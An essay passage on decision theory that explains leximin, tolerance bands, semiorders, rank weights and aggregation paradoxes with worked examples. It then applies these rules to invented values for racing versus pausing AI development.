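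### How a band can produce a cycle

Take a band of 1 and three options, A = (0, 30), B = (1, 20) and C = (2, 10).

| Comparison | Difference at the worst rank | Difference at the second rank | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, ignored | 10 in A's favour | A |
| B and C | 1, ignored | 10 in B's favour | B |
| A and C | 2 in C's favour | not compared | C |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Moving from C to B, or from B to A, lowers the worst outcome by 1 point, which is within the band, so it counts as a tie. Moving from C to A lowers it by 2 points, which is outside the band, so C beats A.

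None of the three options is best, because the rule ranks each one below another. If someone compares the options two at a time and keeps the winner, the result depends on the order. Starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B. The option left out of the first comparison always wins, so whoever sets the order controls the choice.

A cycle can also lead to losses. With a band of 1.5, the three verdicts are the same. Suppose someone holds B and can swap options for a fee that lowers every outcome by 0.1. They would swap B for A, A for C, and C for B, and end up with B again, worth 0.3 less in every outcome. Economists call such a person a money pump. According to Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), most theorists conclude that such preferences are irrational, though a few disagree.

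A cycle needs at least three options. With only two, the rule compares one pair of lists, finds the first rank where they differ by more than the band, and gives one verdict. But a choice between two policies often becomes a choice among several once people propose variations, and the chooser then has to check for cycles.

One way to rule out cycles is to sort all the options' values at each rank and look for chains of steps that are each within the band but add up to more than it, like 0, 1, 2 with a band of 1. If there are none, the values at each rank fall into separate clusters, the band treats each cluster as a tie, and no cycle is possible.

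### Semiorders and Tversky's experiments

The psychologist Duncan Luce worked out the mathematics of a tolerance band in 1956 and called the resulting ranking a semiorder. In a semiorder, one item ranks above another only if its value is higher by more than a fixed margin. With a margin of 1, for example, 0 ties with 1 and 1 ties with 2, but 2 ranks above 0. Ties therefore don't always carry over from one pair to the next, but ranking above does, so a semiorder contains no cycles. If the farmer compared only worst outcomes with this margin, C would beat A and the other two pairs would be tied. The cycle appears when the second-worst outcomes are used to break those ties. Tversky called the combined rule a lexicographic semiorder.

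In Tversky's first experiment, students chose between five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize. The chances appeared only as sectors of a disc, so small differences were hard to see. Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who seemed likely to choose in cycles. Each of these compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. For six of the eight, the more frequent choices formed a cycle. They tended to take the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Most participants said afterwards that people's preferences should not form cycles, and some found it very hard to believe theirs had.

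Researchers still dispute whether these students really had cyclical preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that Tversky's statistics did not allow for participants whose true preferences differed from one another. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered the data and argued that there was no unambiguous evidence of cycles, and Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder. The most recent reanalysis, by Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) in *Violations of transitive preference*, is more favourable to Tversky. It combined the original data with four replications. For two-thirds of the participants whose choices could be predicted, a model that implies cycles fitted best. For some of them, though, a model in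 which people weigh every difference did better than one in which they ignore small ones.

The dispute is about psychology and doesn't affect the cycle among A, B and C, which follows from arithmetic. Discounting small differences gradually, instead of ignoring them, can still produce cycles. Tversky proved this for rules that convert the difference on each attribute into an advantage and add up the advantages. With three or more attributes, such a rule avoids cycles only if every advantage is proportional to the difference. Ranks behave like attributes here, as long as the changes are too small to alter their order.

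Tversky did not think using a lexicographic semiorder was necessarily irrational. It saves effort and may approximate a person's real preferences very well, provided nobody has designed the options to exploit it. That seems a fair defence of an employer reading job applications. It is weaker where interested parties can propose the options, because each can offer something slightly worse in the worst case and much better otherwise. Tversky describes a car buyer who accepts one accessory after another because each adds so little to the price, and finally faces a bill $504 above the price of the basic model.

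### Comparing every option with the best

Henzinger and colleagues found that a rule based on pairwise comparisons with a tolerance can leave no acceptable option at all. They propose a rule that always leaves at least one:

1. Find the best worst value among all the options, and discard every option that falls short of it by more than the band.
2. Among the options that remain, find the best second-worst value, and again discard those that fall short by more than the band.
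3. Continue to the last rank, and choose from whatever is left.

The best worst value among A, B and C is C's 2. A band of 1 therefore eliminates A, whose worst value is 0, and leaves B and C. B then wins at the second rank by 20 to 10.

Henzinger and colleagues also prove that the best values found at successive ranks, here 2 and then 20, form a list that leximin ranks at least as high as the list from any narrower band. They show that the chosen option's values differ from that list by at most the band's width at every rank, as (1, 20) is within 1 of (2, 20). The procedure also tolerates some error in the estimates. If every estimate is within 0.1 of the truth, a band of 1 works like a band somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2 applied to the true values.

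The drawback is that the choice between two options can depend on a third. If only A and B are available, both pass the first step and A wins by 30 to 20. Adding C eliminates A, so the choice switches to B, even though C is not chosen. The pairwise comparisons still form a cycle, and the procedure determines only what to choose when all three options are available. A chooser using it should therefore fix the list of options beforehand, because anyone who prefers B to A has a reason to propose C.

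### Sorting outcomes into fixed classes

A second repair sorts outcomes into classes, such as "catastrophic", "severe" and "tolerable", and applies leximin to the classes instead of the outcomes' values. Two outcomes in the same class count as equally bad. This cannot produce a cycle, because an outcome's class doesn't depend on what it is compared with, and leximin gives an ordinary ranking of the resulting lists of classes from best to worst.

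If we group values into classes five units wide, starting at 0, the worst values of A, B and C all fall in the lowest class, so they tie. Their second-worst values of 30, 20 and 10 fall in different classes, so the ranking is A, B, C. Exact leximin ranks them in the reverse order.

The sensitivity to small differences now occurs at the boundaries between classes. Values of 4.9 and 5.0 belong to different classes, while 5.0 and 9.9 belong to the same one. So (5.0, 5.0) beats (4.9, 1000), and choosing it gives up 995 points in one outcome to gain 0.1 in the other, or 9,950 points lost for each point gained. The ratio would be far higher if 4.9 were 4.999999. (5.0, 5.0) and (9.9, 9.9) tie, even though the second is better in every outcome. The chooser can break such ties with exact leximin. This can't create a cycle, because it only orders options that the classes leave tied.

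Grouping outcomes into classes makes it rarer for a small difference to decide a comparison. If classes are five units wide and their boundaries fall at random, a gap of 0.1 has a 2% chance of straddling a boundary. Wider classes reduce the chance further but treat larger differences as ties. If all disasters with a million or more deaths are in one class, a million deaths and a billion deaths count as equally bad.

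A boundary is easiest to defend where something important changes, such as between an injury that heals and one that doesn't, or a loss a company can absorb and one that bankrupts it. Outcomes on either side may then have very different values, in which case the scale was wrong to place them so close together. If the boundary is just a round number like 5, the chooser should move it up and down by the likely error of estimate, say to 4.8 and 5.2. If the verdict changes within that range, it has little support.

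### What approximate leximin algorithms guarantee

Computer scientists who use leximin to divide resources fairly accept small errors for a different reason. Their programs work up from the worst rank, and each step may be too hard to solve exactly, so the researchers have had to define how far a solution can fall short and still be acceptable.

*Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) shows that two obvious definitions of an approximate leximin solution fail. Suppose the exact leximin solution gives three people 1, 2 and 3, and the permitted error is 10%. The first definition accepts any solution that gives at least 90% of each of these values. It therefore accepts (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) even if (0.9, 1000, 1000) is also available, which is just as good for the worst-off person and far better for the other two. The second definition requires at least 90% of the best value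 available at each rank, given the shortfall already allowed at lower ranks. If (0.9, 1000, 1000) is available, the second-worst value must then be at least 900, so the exact leximin solution doesn't qualify.

Under their own definition, a solution is acceptable unless some alternative is better at one rank by more than a permitted error and no worse at any lower rank. The permitted error can be a fixed amount, a percentage or a combination. In one of their examples, the options are (1, 10, 15), (1, 40, 60) and (2, 20, 30). With a permitted error of 1, the last two are acceptable. The first is not, because each of the others is much better at the second rank and no worse at the lowest.

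This relation never produces a cycle, but it leaves many pairs unranked. With a permitted error of 1, C beats A, but B is unranked against both, so B and C are both acceptable. X and Y are both acceptable too. The exact leximin solution is always acceptable, however much worse it is at higher ranks, so the definition allows a chooser to avoid hypersensitivity but doesn't require it.

Hartman and colleagues then prove how errors carry through the calculation. If each step of their algorithm can be off by a fixed amount, the final solution is acceptable with that same permitted error, however many people are involved. If each step reaches at least a fraction α of the best value, the final solution meets the definition with the fraction

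α² / (1 − α + α²).

For α = 0.9, this is about 0.89, so the overall guarantee is only slightly weaker than the guarantee for a single step.

*Fairly Wired* (2025), a paper on dividing electricity, sets the tolerance as a percentage. An allocation is acceptable if leximin ranks it at least as high as every alternative after we reduce the alternatives' values to, say, 99%. The algorithms in the paper can get as close to 100% as the user likes, but getting closer takes longer to calculate. Percentages suit quantities with a natural zero. On many scales of outcome value the zero is arbitrary, and subtracting 90 from everything turns 95 and 100, which differ by 5%, into 5 and 10, which differ by 50%. A percentage also gives no leeway at zero. By this definition, (0, 1000) is unacceptable if (0.001, 0.001) is available, whatever the percentage.

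An acceptable solution can be far from the exact one. In *Lexicographic Optimization*, Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024) construct a continuous range of options in which the exact leximin solution is (0, 0, 1). With a tolerance of 0.01, the rank-by-rank method can return (−0.0001, 0.005, 0.75). Narrowing the tolerance brings the first two values as close to 0 as we like, but the third stays at 0.75. Hartman and colleagues' definition accepts such a result, since the exact solution does worse at the second rank. Abernethy and colleagues require every value to be close to the exact solution's or above it, so they count the result as a failure. They prove that a narrow enough tolerance prevents such failures when the options are all the possible mixtures of a finite number of alternatives.

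### The choice that remains

The five rules disagree even about A, B and C.

| Rule | Chosen from A, B and C | Chosen from A and B only |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leximin | C | B |
| Pairwise band of 1 | none, because of the cycle | A |
| Band of 1 below the best at each rank | B | A |
| Classes five units wide | A | A |
| Hartman and colleagues, permitted error of 1 | B or C | A or B |

A cleverer band would still have a cost. We can start with an option worth (10, 10) and repeatedly lower the worse value by 0.01 while raising the better one by as much as we like. After a thousand steps, the worse value is 0 and the better one is enormous. If a rule ranks every pair of options without cycles, and some gain is always large enough to make each step an improvement, then the last option must be better than the first. A fall from 10 to 0 in the worst outcome can then be outweighed, so the worst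 outcome doesn't have absolute priority.

Someone who wants to keep that priority has two choices. They can accept every step and still rank the first option above the last, which creates a cycle, as the pairwise band does. Or they can reject at least one of the thousand steps however large the gain, which creates a sharp boundary somewhere within a hundredth of a point, as fixed classes do. Leaving some pairs unranked, as Hartman and colleagues do, avoids the cycle but also creates a sharp boundary, because an option becomes unacceptable as soon as its shortfall exceeds the permitted error.

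With only two options, a plain band is probably the best of these repairs, because it can't produce a cycle and its one sharp edge is easy to test by varying the width. With more options, fixed classes are safer if there are natural places to draw the lines. If there are none, it is hard to see why a hundredth of a point should matter more at one place on the scale than at another, and it may be better to give up absolute priority and put a heavy but finite weight on the worst outcomes.

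## How to replace absolute priority with weights, and what that costs

A chooser can add up each option's values, counting bad outcomes more heavily, instead of comparing options one rank at a time. Bad outcomes still have priority, but a large gain elsewhere can outweigh a small loss in one of them. Each option gets a single score, so the ranking contains no cycles, and a tiny change in one value changes the score only slightly. The weights can depend on an outcome's rank or on its value.

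### Weights that depend on rank

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the worst outcome, 0.3 for the second-worst and 0.1 for the best. X = (0, 10, 1000) then scores 3 + 100 = 103, and Y = (0, 11, 12) scores 3.3 + 1.2 = 4.5, so X wins. One point at the worst rank counts as much as six at the best rank, and one point at the second-worst rank counts as much as three at the best. If X's worst value falls by a thousandth of a point, its score drops by 0.0006 and X still wins.

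More extreme weights bring the rule closer to leximin. If each rank has k times the weight of the next one up, Y beats X once k exceeds 988. For any two lists, the weights agree with leximin once k is large enough, but no single k works for every pair. With k = 1,000, for example, X wins again if its best value rises above 1,012.

A drawback of rank weights, which leximin avoids, is that an outcome that is the same under both options can affect the choice. Suppose one option is worth 10 in each of two circumstances, the other is worth 8 in the first and 15 in the second, and both are worth the same in a third.

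| Shared value | Score of (10, 10) | Score of (8, 15) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.9 | (10, 10) |
| 100 | 19 | 19.3 | (8, 15) |

When the shared value is low, it gets the largest weight, and the other two values get 0.3 and 0.1. When the shared value is high, the other two get 0.6 and 0.3. Many decision theorists accept the sure-thing principle, that a circumstance in which the options do equally well should never influence the choice. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2017) defends rank weighting and rejects the principle.

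Buchak's version attaches weights to probabilities instead of places in a list. In one example, somebody with a dull job worth 4 could join a start-up worth 1 with probability 0.2, 4 with probability 0.5, 6 with probability 0.29 and 7 with probability 0.01. The start-up's expected value is 4.01, slightly more than the present job. A cautious person might square the probability of each successive improvement:

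- The start-up is certain to be worth at least 1, which counts in full.
- It has an 80% chance of being worth at least 3 more, which gets a weight of 0.64.
- It has a 30% chance of being worth at least another 2, which gets a weight of 0.09.
- It has a 1% chance of being worth 1 more still, which gets a weight of 0.0001.

The total is about 3.1, so this person keeps the job. Maximin is the limiting case, in which a benefit gets no weight unless it is certain.

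With three equally probable circumstances, squaring gives the ranks weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, close to the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 above. With these weights, X beats Y by about 114 to 5. Splitting a circumstance in two makes no difference, because its probability is split as well. But someone choosing under ignorance has no probabilities, and has to fix the list of circumstances before assigning rank weights.

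### Weights that depend on value

The other method applies a concave function to each value before adding, so that each further point adds less than the one before. One example is −exp(−0.1u), where u is the outcome value. A small gain at level 10 then counts about 403 times as much as one at level 70, because exp(6) is about 403. X's total is −1.37 and Y's is −1.63, so this method ranks X above Y.

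If we replace 0.1 with a larger number a, the priority becomes more extreme, and Y wins once a exceeds about 0.48. To see why the rule approaches leximin, suppose leximin's winner is ahead by a gap g at the deciding rank, where the loser has the value x. Let m be the number of ranks from there up, including the deciding one. Ignoring the tied ranks below, the loser's total is at most −exp(−ax), and the winner's is at least −m·exp(−a(x + g)). The winner is therefore ahead whenever

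a > ln(m) / g,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The same inequality shows how closely the rule follows leximin at moderate settings. With a = 0.1 and two ranks left to compare, any gap of more than about 6.9 points decides the choice, whatever the chooser gives up. Much smaller gaps can also decide it if the better outcomes are already very good. For example, the rule ranks (10.001, 103) above (10, 1,000,000), so a gain of a thousandth of a point outweighs a loss of almost a million. Because −exp(−0.1u) never rises above 0, all possible gains above level 103 add very little to the total.

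A function without a ceiling, such as the square root or the logarithm, avoids that result. Adding logarithms ranks options in the same order as the geometric mean, which Diaz discusses as a way to compare search systems. The geometric mean ranks (0.1, 0.9, 1) above (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), while leximin does the opposite. But a single 0 makes the geometric mean 0, so researchers who use it for search systems replace each zero with a tiny number such as 0.00001, and that arbitrary number affects the ranking.

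Rank weights and value-based weights both need a scale that measures the size of differences, but value-based weights also depend on the scale's unit or its zero point. Rank weights give the same ranking if we multiply all the values by a positive number or add a constant. With −exp(−0.1u), adding a constant doesn't change the ranking, but doubling every value can, because it has the same effect as raising 0.1 to 0.2. With logarithms, adding a constant can change the ranking, but doubling every value doesn't. A chooser who can't say where zero lies, or how large one unit is, should prefer rank weights.

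### Three simpler compromises

Hurwicz's rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst values. With a weight of 0.1 on the best, X scores 100 and Y scores 1.2. The rule ignores everything in between, so it rates (0, 0, 1000) and (0, 999, 1000) as equally good. It is also still hypersensitive to the worst value when the loss falls in the middle. For example, it ranks (0.001, 0.001, 1000) above (0, 999, 1000), even though the worst value is only 0.001 higher and the middle value is almost 999 lower.

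*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains why Hurwicz ignored the outcomes between the best and the worst. Suppose that the order in which we list the circumstances makes no difference, and that we can merge two circumstances whenever each option has the same outcome in both. Then (0, 0, 1000) and (0, 1000, 1000) must be equally good, because each reduces to (0, 1000). The option (0, 999, 1000) lies between them, so it must be equally good too. But (0, 1000, 1000) is never worse than (0, 0, 1000) and is sometimes better, so most people would consider it preferable. Anyone who agrees has to let the division into circumstances matter, as leximin and rank weights do.

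Another compromise is to maximise the average subject to a guaranteed floor, the rule that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose. With a floor of 0, both X and Y qualify, and the rule picks X because its average is higher. With a floor of 10, (10, 10) qualifies but (9.99, 1000) does not, so the chooser gives up 990 points to gain a hundredth of a point. Above the floor, the rule gives worse outcomes no priority. If no option meets the floor, the chooser needs a second rule.

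Diaz also suggests a smoothed version of leximin, which compares averages of several neighbouring ranks instead of single values. Averaging one rank at a time gives ordinary leximin, and averaging the whole list gives the plain average. Sizes in between can reverse leximin's ranking. With two ranks per average, for example, the rule ranks (0, 0.25, 0.25) above (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), because the two lowest values add up to 0.25 in the first list and 0.2 in the second. But it still ranks Y above X, because Y's two lowest values add up to 11 and X's to 10, and the 988 points at the third rank don't affect the result.

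| Rule | X | Y | When a tiny gap can still outweigh a huge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 103 | 4.5 | never |
| Sum of −exp(−0.1u) | −1.37 | −1.63 | when the better outcomes are already very good |
| Hurwicz, 0.1 on the best | 100 | 1.2 | when the loss falls between the worst and the best |
| Floor of 0, then the average | 337 | 7.7 | when an option just misses the floor |
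| Smoothed leximin, two ranks at a time | 10 | 11 | when the loss falls outside the ranks that decide |

For a short list of outcomes, rank weights deal with hypersensitivity most reliably.

### How much priority to give

None of these rules specifies what the weights should be. Buchak's guidance for people who choose on behalf of others is to adopt the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable, unless they know the other person's own attitude. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt a shoulder, and a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, whereas ice would help a pulled muscle slightly and do nothing for a spasm. Buchak thinks you should choose ice, even if you would risk heat yourself, because you don't know whether your acquaintance would accept the risk.

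That excludes maximin. Buchak thinks that somebody who never leaves home for fear of a car accident is consistent but unreasonable. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, you should use heat. The principle therefore supports giving bad outcomes a heavy but finite weight, though people will disagree about where reasonable caution ends.

The right weight may also depend on how well things are going overall. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but in a disaster many switch to those most likely to survive. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, model this with a mix of the average and the minimum in which the minimum counts for more as overall welfare rises. In their simplest version, which suits survival probabilities, the weight on the minimum equals the option's own score. The score is then

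average / (1 + average − minimum).

Suppose there is one ventilator for two patients, and their chances of survival can be either 0.6 each or 0.4 and 0.9. The first option scores higher, at 0.6 to 0.52. If all the chances are a tenth as high, the second option scores higher, at about 0.063 to 0.06.

A fixed threshold for switching between rules can contradict itself, which is a reason to let the score set its own weight instead. Suppose a hospital maximises average survival when welfare is below some level and protects the worst off when welfare is above it. Maximising the average could lift welfare above the threshold, but protecting the worst off could then push it back below. Echenique and colleagues also describe rules that give the worst off more priority as welfare falls, which might suit school spending in a recession. Anyone who wants the weight to vary therefore has to choose whether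 priority for the worst off rises or falls with welfare.

### How modest priority becomes extreme

Most people who reject leximin still want to give the worse off some priority. *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson 2022) shows that this priority is harder to keep moderate than it seems, because a preference that looks reasonable in small choices can commit someone to an extreme one in large choices. The argument adapts a result about attitudes to risk by the economist Matthew Rabin.

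Suppose someone adds up values after applying a concave function f. They would rather two people both have w than that one has w − 0.5 and the other w + 1, and they have this preference at every level w. We can start at w = 100:

1. Because they prefer (100, 100) to (99.5, 101), the step from 100 to 101 must be worth less than the step from 99.5 to 100. Call the value of that half-point step D.
2. Because they also prefer (101, 101) to (100.5, 102), the step from 101 to 102 must be worth less than the step from 100.5 to 101.
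3. Since f is concave, the half point from 100.5 to 101 is worth at most half of the whole step from 100 to 101. So the step from 101 to 102 is worth less than half as much as the one before it.
4. The same reasoning applies at every level, so each further point is worth less than half the previous one. All the gains above 100, however large, are together worth less than D + D/2 + D/4 + …, which equals 2D.
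5. A fall from 100 to 99 costs at least 2D, because concavity makes the half point from 99 to 99.5 worth at least as much as the half point from 99.5 to 100.

This person must therefore prefer (100, 100) to (99, 100 + G) for every G, however large. Because they refused to take half a point from one person to give another a whole point, they must also refuse to take one point to give another a billion.

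Weaker preferences lead to the same conclusion, but more slowly. The table shows some of Nebel and Stefánsson's results for two people who start at the same level.

| Small trade refused at every level | Large trade that must then be refused |
|---|---|
| One loses 0.75, the other gains 1 | One loses 4, the other gains any amount |
| One loses 0.9, the other gains 1 | One loses 8, the other gains any amount |
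| One loses 0.95, the other gains 1 | One loses 15, the other gains any amount |
| One loses 0.99, the other gains 1 | One loses 75, the other gains any amount |

It doesn't help much to reply that the worse off deserve no priority once they are very well off. Suppose someone refuses to trade a loss of 0.75 for a gain of 1, but only at levels up to 100. They must still prefer a society in which everyone has 75 to one in which half the people have 55 and the other half have 1.67 million.

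Rank weights avoid this argument, because refusing to take 0.5 from one person to give another 1 implies only that the worse-off of the two gets more than twice the weight. But large populations create a different problem. Suppose 10,000 people are ranked by welfare, and the chooser would refuse to take 0.9 from one person to give 1 to their neighbour in the ranking if the two start out level. If this holds for every pair of neighbours, each person's weight must be at most 0.9 times that of the next person down. Over 5,000 places, the weights shrink by a factor of about 6 × 10²²⁸. The chooser must therefore prefer equality to taking 2 points from each person in half the population and giving each of the others 10²²⁹ points. If the chooser refuses such trades only among the worst-off tenth, they must still refuse to take 2 points from each person in one tenth of the population when everyone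 else would gain 10⁴³ points.

This second problem hardly arises with a short list of outcomes. With three ranks, weights that shrink by a tenth from one rank to the next are in the ratio 1 : 0.9 : 0.81, so a point at the worst rank outweighs only about 1.2 points at the best. Applying the same ratio to 10,000 simulated scenarios would bring the problem back. The weights that come from squaring probabilities avoid it, because they are proportional to 1, 3, 5 and so on, starting from the best rank, which makes neighbouring weights nearly equal except near that rank. As Nebel and Stefánsson point out, these weights would rule out the 0.9-for-1 trade only among roughly the ten best-off people, which is an odd place to be most concerned about inequality.

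Nebel and Stefánsson see three ways to respond. The first, which they favour, is to look for a theory that fits intuitions about both the small trades and the extreme cases. They are not optimistic about finding one, because a rule that subtracts a multiple of the spread from the average has a similar problem. The second is to accept the extreme verdicts, but anyone willing to do that has little reason left to reject leximin. The third is to decide that refusing the small trades was a mistake, which moves the chooser towards comparing totals.

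For someone whose main worry is hypersensitivity, the third response has the fewest drawbacks. With logarithms, for example, the chooser refuses the 0.9-for-1 trade only when both people are below level 9. At level 75, a gain of 9 for one person outweighs a loss of 8 for another. This gives very badly off people strong priority and well-off people almost none, which seems close to what most opponents of leximin want. But it requires a meaningful zero point, and it won't satisfy anyone who thinks small inequalities matter as much at level 75 as at low levels.

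### One person against many

Another difficulty concerns the number of people on each side. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician, Jones, trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving very painful shocks. Rescuing Jones would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. If we add up the viewers' small losses, they outweigh Jones's agony once the audience is large enough, a conclusion most people find unacceptable. Leximin protects Jones, but it would also require millions of people to suffer severely to spare one worse-off person a pinprick.

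In 2010, the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden called these the tyranny of aggregation and the tyranny of non-aggregation. They proved that no consistent ranking can avoid both if it also meets three conditions. It must favour a change that benefits everyone, and it must never count against a transfer that narrows the gap between two people without reducing their total. Its verdicts must also stay the same when everyone in the population is copied the same number of times, a condition called replication invariance.

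Sakamoto shows that the last two conditions are unnecessary if the principle of aggregation refers to a fixed number of people. Suppose we accept two moderate-sounding judgements:

- A gain of 10 to one of the poorest people outweighs a loss of 1 to each of any number of rich people.
- A gain of 2 to each of 100 people outweighs a loss of 1 to one person.

Now take a society with 3 poor people and 3,300 rich ones.

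| Stage | Each poor person | Each rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 |
| Each poor person in turn gains 10, and every rich person loses 1 each time | 20 | 97 |
| Each poor person loses 1 eleven times, and a different 100 rich people gain 2 each time | 9 | 99 |

Each step is an improvement according to one of the two judgements, but together the steps leave everyone worse off. Anyone who wants a consistent ranking must therefore give up one of the judgements.

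Fleurbaey and Tungodden's own solution was a set of rank weights that shrink by a constant factor, but these work only in small populations. Sakamoto gives an example with a million people and weights that shrink by 1% per rank, applied to the square root of each person's welfare. People beyond about the thousandth rank hardly count, and the rule ranks leaving everyone at 100 above letting one person fall to 90 so that 999,000 others could rise to 300.

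Replication invariance does a surprising amount of work in these results. Take the strong principle from which Sakamoto derives leximin, that any gain to a worse-off person justifies some smaller loss to any number of better-off people. The loss could be minute, say a millionth of a point for a gain of half a point. We can then get from X to Y as follows:

1. Copy X 989 million times, so that there are 989 million people at each of the levels 0, 10 and 1000.
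2. Raise one person from 10 to 10.5, while everyone at the top loses a millionth of a point. The principle counts this as no worse.
3. Repeat this for everyone else who started at 10. The people at the top have now lost 989 points each, so the population consists of copies of (0, 10.5, 11).
4. The same number of copies of Y = (0, 11, 12) is better still, because nobody does worse and many do better.
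5. By replication invariance, a single Y is better than a single X.

Although the principle requires only a millionth of a point at a time, these steps together give the same ranking as leximin, at the full exchange rate of 988. The same steps work for other pairs of lists, so the principle implies leximin when combined with anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance. Anyone who accepts those three conditions but rejects leximin must also reject the principle, however mild it sounds.

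Sakamoto proposes a weaker requirement, under which large gains must outweigh one person's small loss only when they go to a sufficient share of the population, not just to a fixed number of people. A rule can satisfy this and still protect the very poor from small gains to the rich, provided it gives up replication invariance. Sakamoto's example adds up how far each person falls below a poverty line and combines this total with the average welfare of the whole population. The poverty line acts as a gradual floor, because the penalty for falling slightly below it is small.

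The rule can still sacrifice one person for everybody else. For example, suppose the poverty line is 0, with a weight of 0.2 on the total shortfall and 0.8 on average welfare. In a huge population, the score would rise from 80 to about 140 if one person fell from 0 to −100 and everyone else rose from 100 to 200. Sakamoto calls this a morbid judgement and suggests capping how much any one person's welfare can count. But then large gains to people near the cap would count for almost nothing.

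Giving up replication invariance also has a drawback, because copying both lists can reverse the choice between them. With the same weights, (−10, 30) beats (0, 10) by 6 to 4. If we copy each list three times, the total shortfall triples while the average stays the same, and (0, 10) wins by 4 to 2. In a society, that may be defensible, because three people in poverty are worse than one. But when the values belong to possible outcomes, listing each circumstance three times doesn't change the options, so it shouldn't change the choice. Using the average shortfall instead of the total would fix this, but in a large enough population, tiny gains to everyone else could then outweigh one person's fall into misery.

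## Racing or pausing AI when the second-worst outcomes nearly match

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an enforced global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Some people inside the industry also want to slow down, and CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* covers their July 2026 appeal. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios story, reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely.

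Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and careful developers can build it safely. A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a global, verifiable pause that included China. President Trump rejects even a slowdown, which PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) both attribute to competition with China. Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford to follow and start-ups can't.

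These people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, what rivals would do and how much good AI could do. Someone who distrusts every probability in the debate might turn to leximin instead.

### Two sets of invented values

Suppose such a person compares racing with pausing. The outcomes and values here are invented. The worst outcome under either policy is human extinction, which is worth 0. The second-worst outcome of racing is a lasting loss of freedom, for example under a government that uses AI to stay in power for good. The second-worst outcome of pausing is prolonged stagnation, in which development never properly resumes and people keep dying of diseases that AI could have cured.

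Table 1 shows the values of someone who expects large benefits if a race goes well.

| Table 1 | Extinction | Second-worst outcome | Mixed result | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0 | 10 (lasting loss of freedom) | 60 | 100 |
| Pausing | 0 | 11 (prolonged stagnation) | 40 | 70 |

The extinction outcomes tie, so leximin compares the second-worst outcomes and picks pausing, which scores 11 to racing's 10. Pausing gains 1 point there but gives up 20 in the mixed result and 30 in the good one, so the exchange rate is 50 to 1. If the chooser decides that some freedoms would survive and raises racing's second-worst score from 10 to 12, leximin picks racing, which then scores higher at every rank above extinction.

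Table 2 shows the values of someone who thinks that AI built in a hurry would bring modest benefits at best and that stagnation would be slightly worse than a loss of freedom.

| Table 2 | Extinction | Second-worst outcome | Mixed result | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0 | 11 (lasting loss of freedom) | 30 | 50 |
| Pausing | 0 | 10 (prolonged stagnation) | 60 | 90 |

Leximin now ranks racing first, again because of a gap of 1, at a loss of 70 points in the better outcomes. The objection about small differences therefore favours neither side. Someone who wants to race can use it against the verdict in Table 1, but would then have to reject the verdict in Table 2 too.

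How we describe the second-worst outcomes matters as much as the numbers we assign them. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require a strong control apparatus and push the future in a totalitarian direction, and Amodei fears that authoritarian states could overtake a country that stopped. If the second-worst outcome of pausing is the same loss of freedom as under racing, both policies in Table 1 have 10 at the second rank. Leximin then compares the third rank, where racing is better by 60 to 40.

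### What bands and weights change

A tolerance band of 2 treats 10 and 11 as tied, so the third rank decides and both verdicts change. Racing wins in Table 1 by 60 to 40, and pausing wins in Table 2 by 60 to 30. Other widths give the same winners, from 1 up to just under 30 in Table 1 and from 1 up to just under 40 in Table 2.

Rank weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, starting from the worst outcome, also reverse both verdicts.

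| Rule | Table 1 | Table 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | Pausing | Racing |
| Band of 2 | Racing | Pausing |
| Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Racing, by 25 to 18.3 | Pausing, by 24 to 14.3 |
| Plain average | Racing, by 42.5 to 30.25 | Pausing, by 40 to 22.75 |

With only two policies, a band can't produce a cycle, but the public debate includes more than two. Suppose somebody adds a permanent ban to Table 1, worth (0, 13, 30, 35). The ban has the best second-worst outcome, perhaps because people would adapt to a settled rule, but it gives up most of the benefits. With a band of 2:

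- Racing beats pausing, because 10 and 11 count as tied and 60 is more than 40.
- Pausing beats the ban, because 11 and 13 count as tied and 40 is more than 30.
- The ban beats racing, because 13 is more than 2 points above 10.

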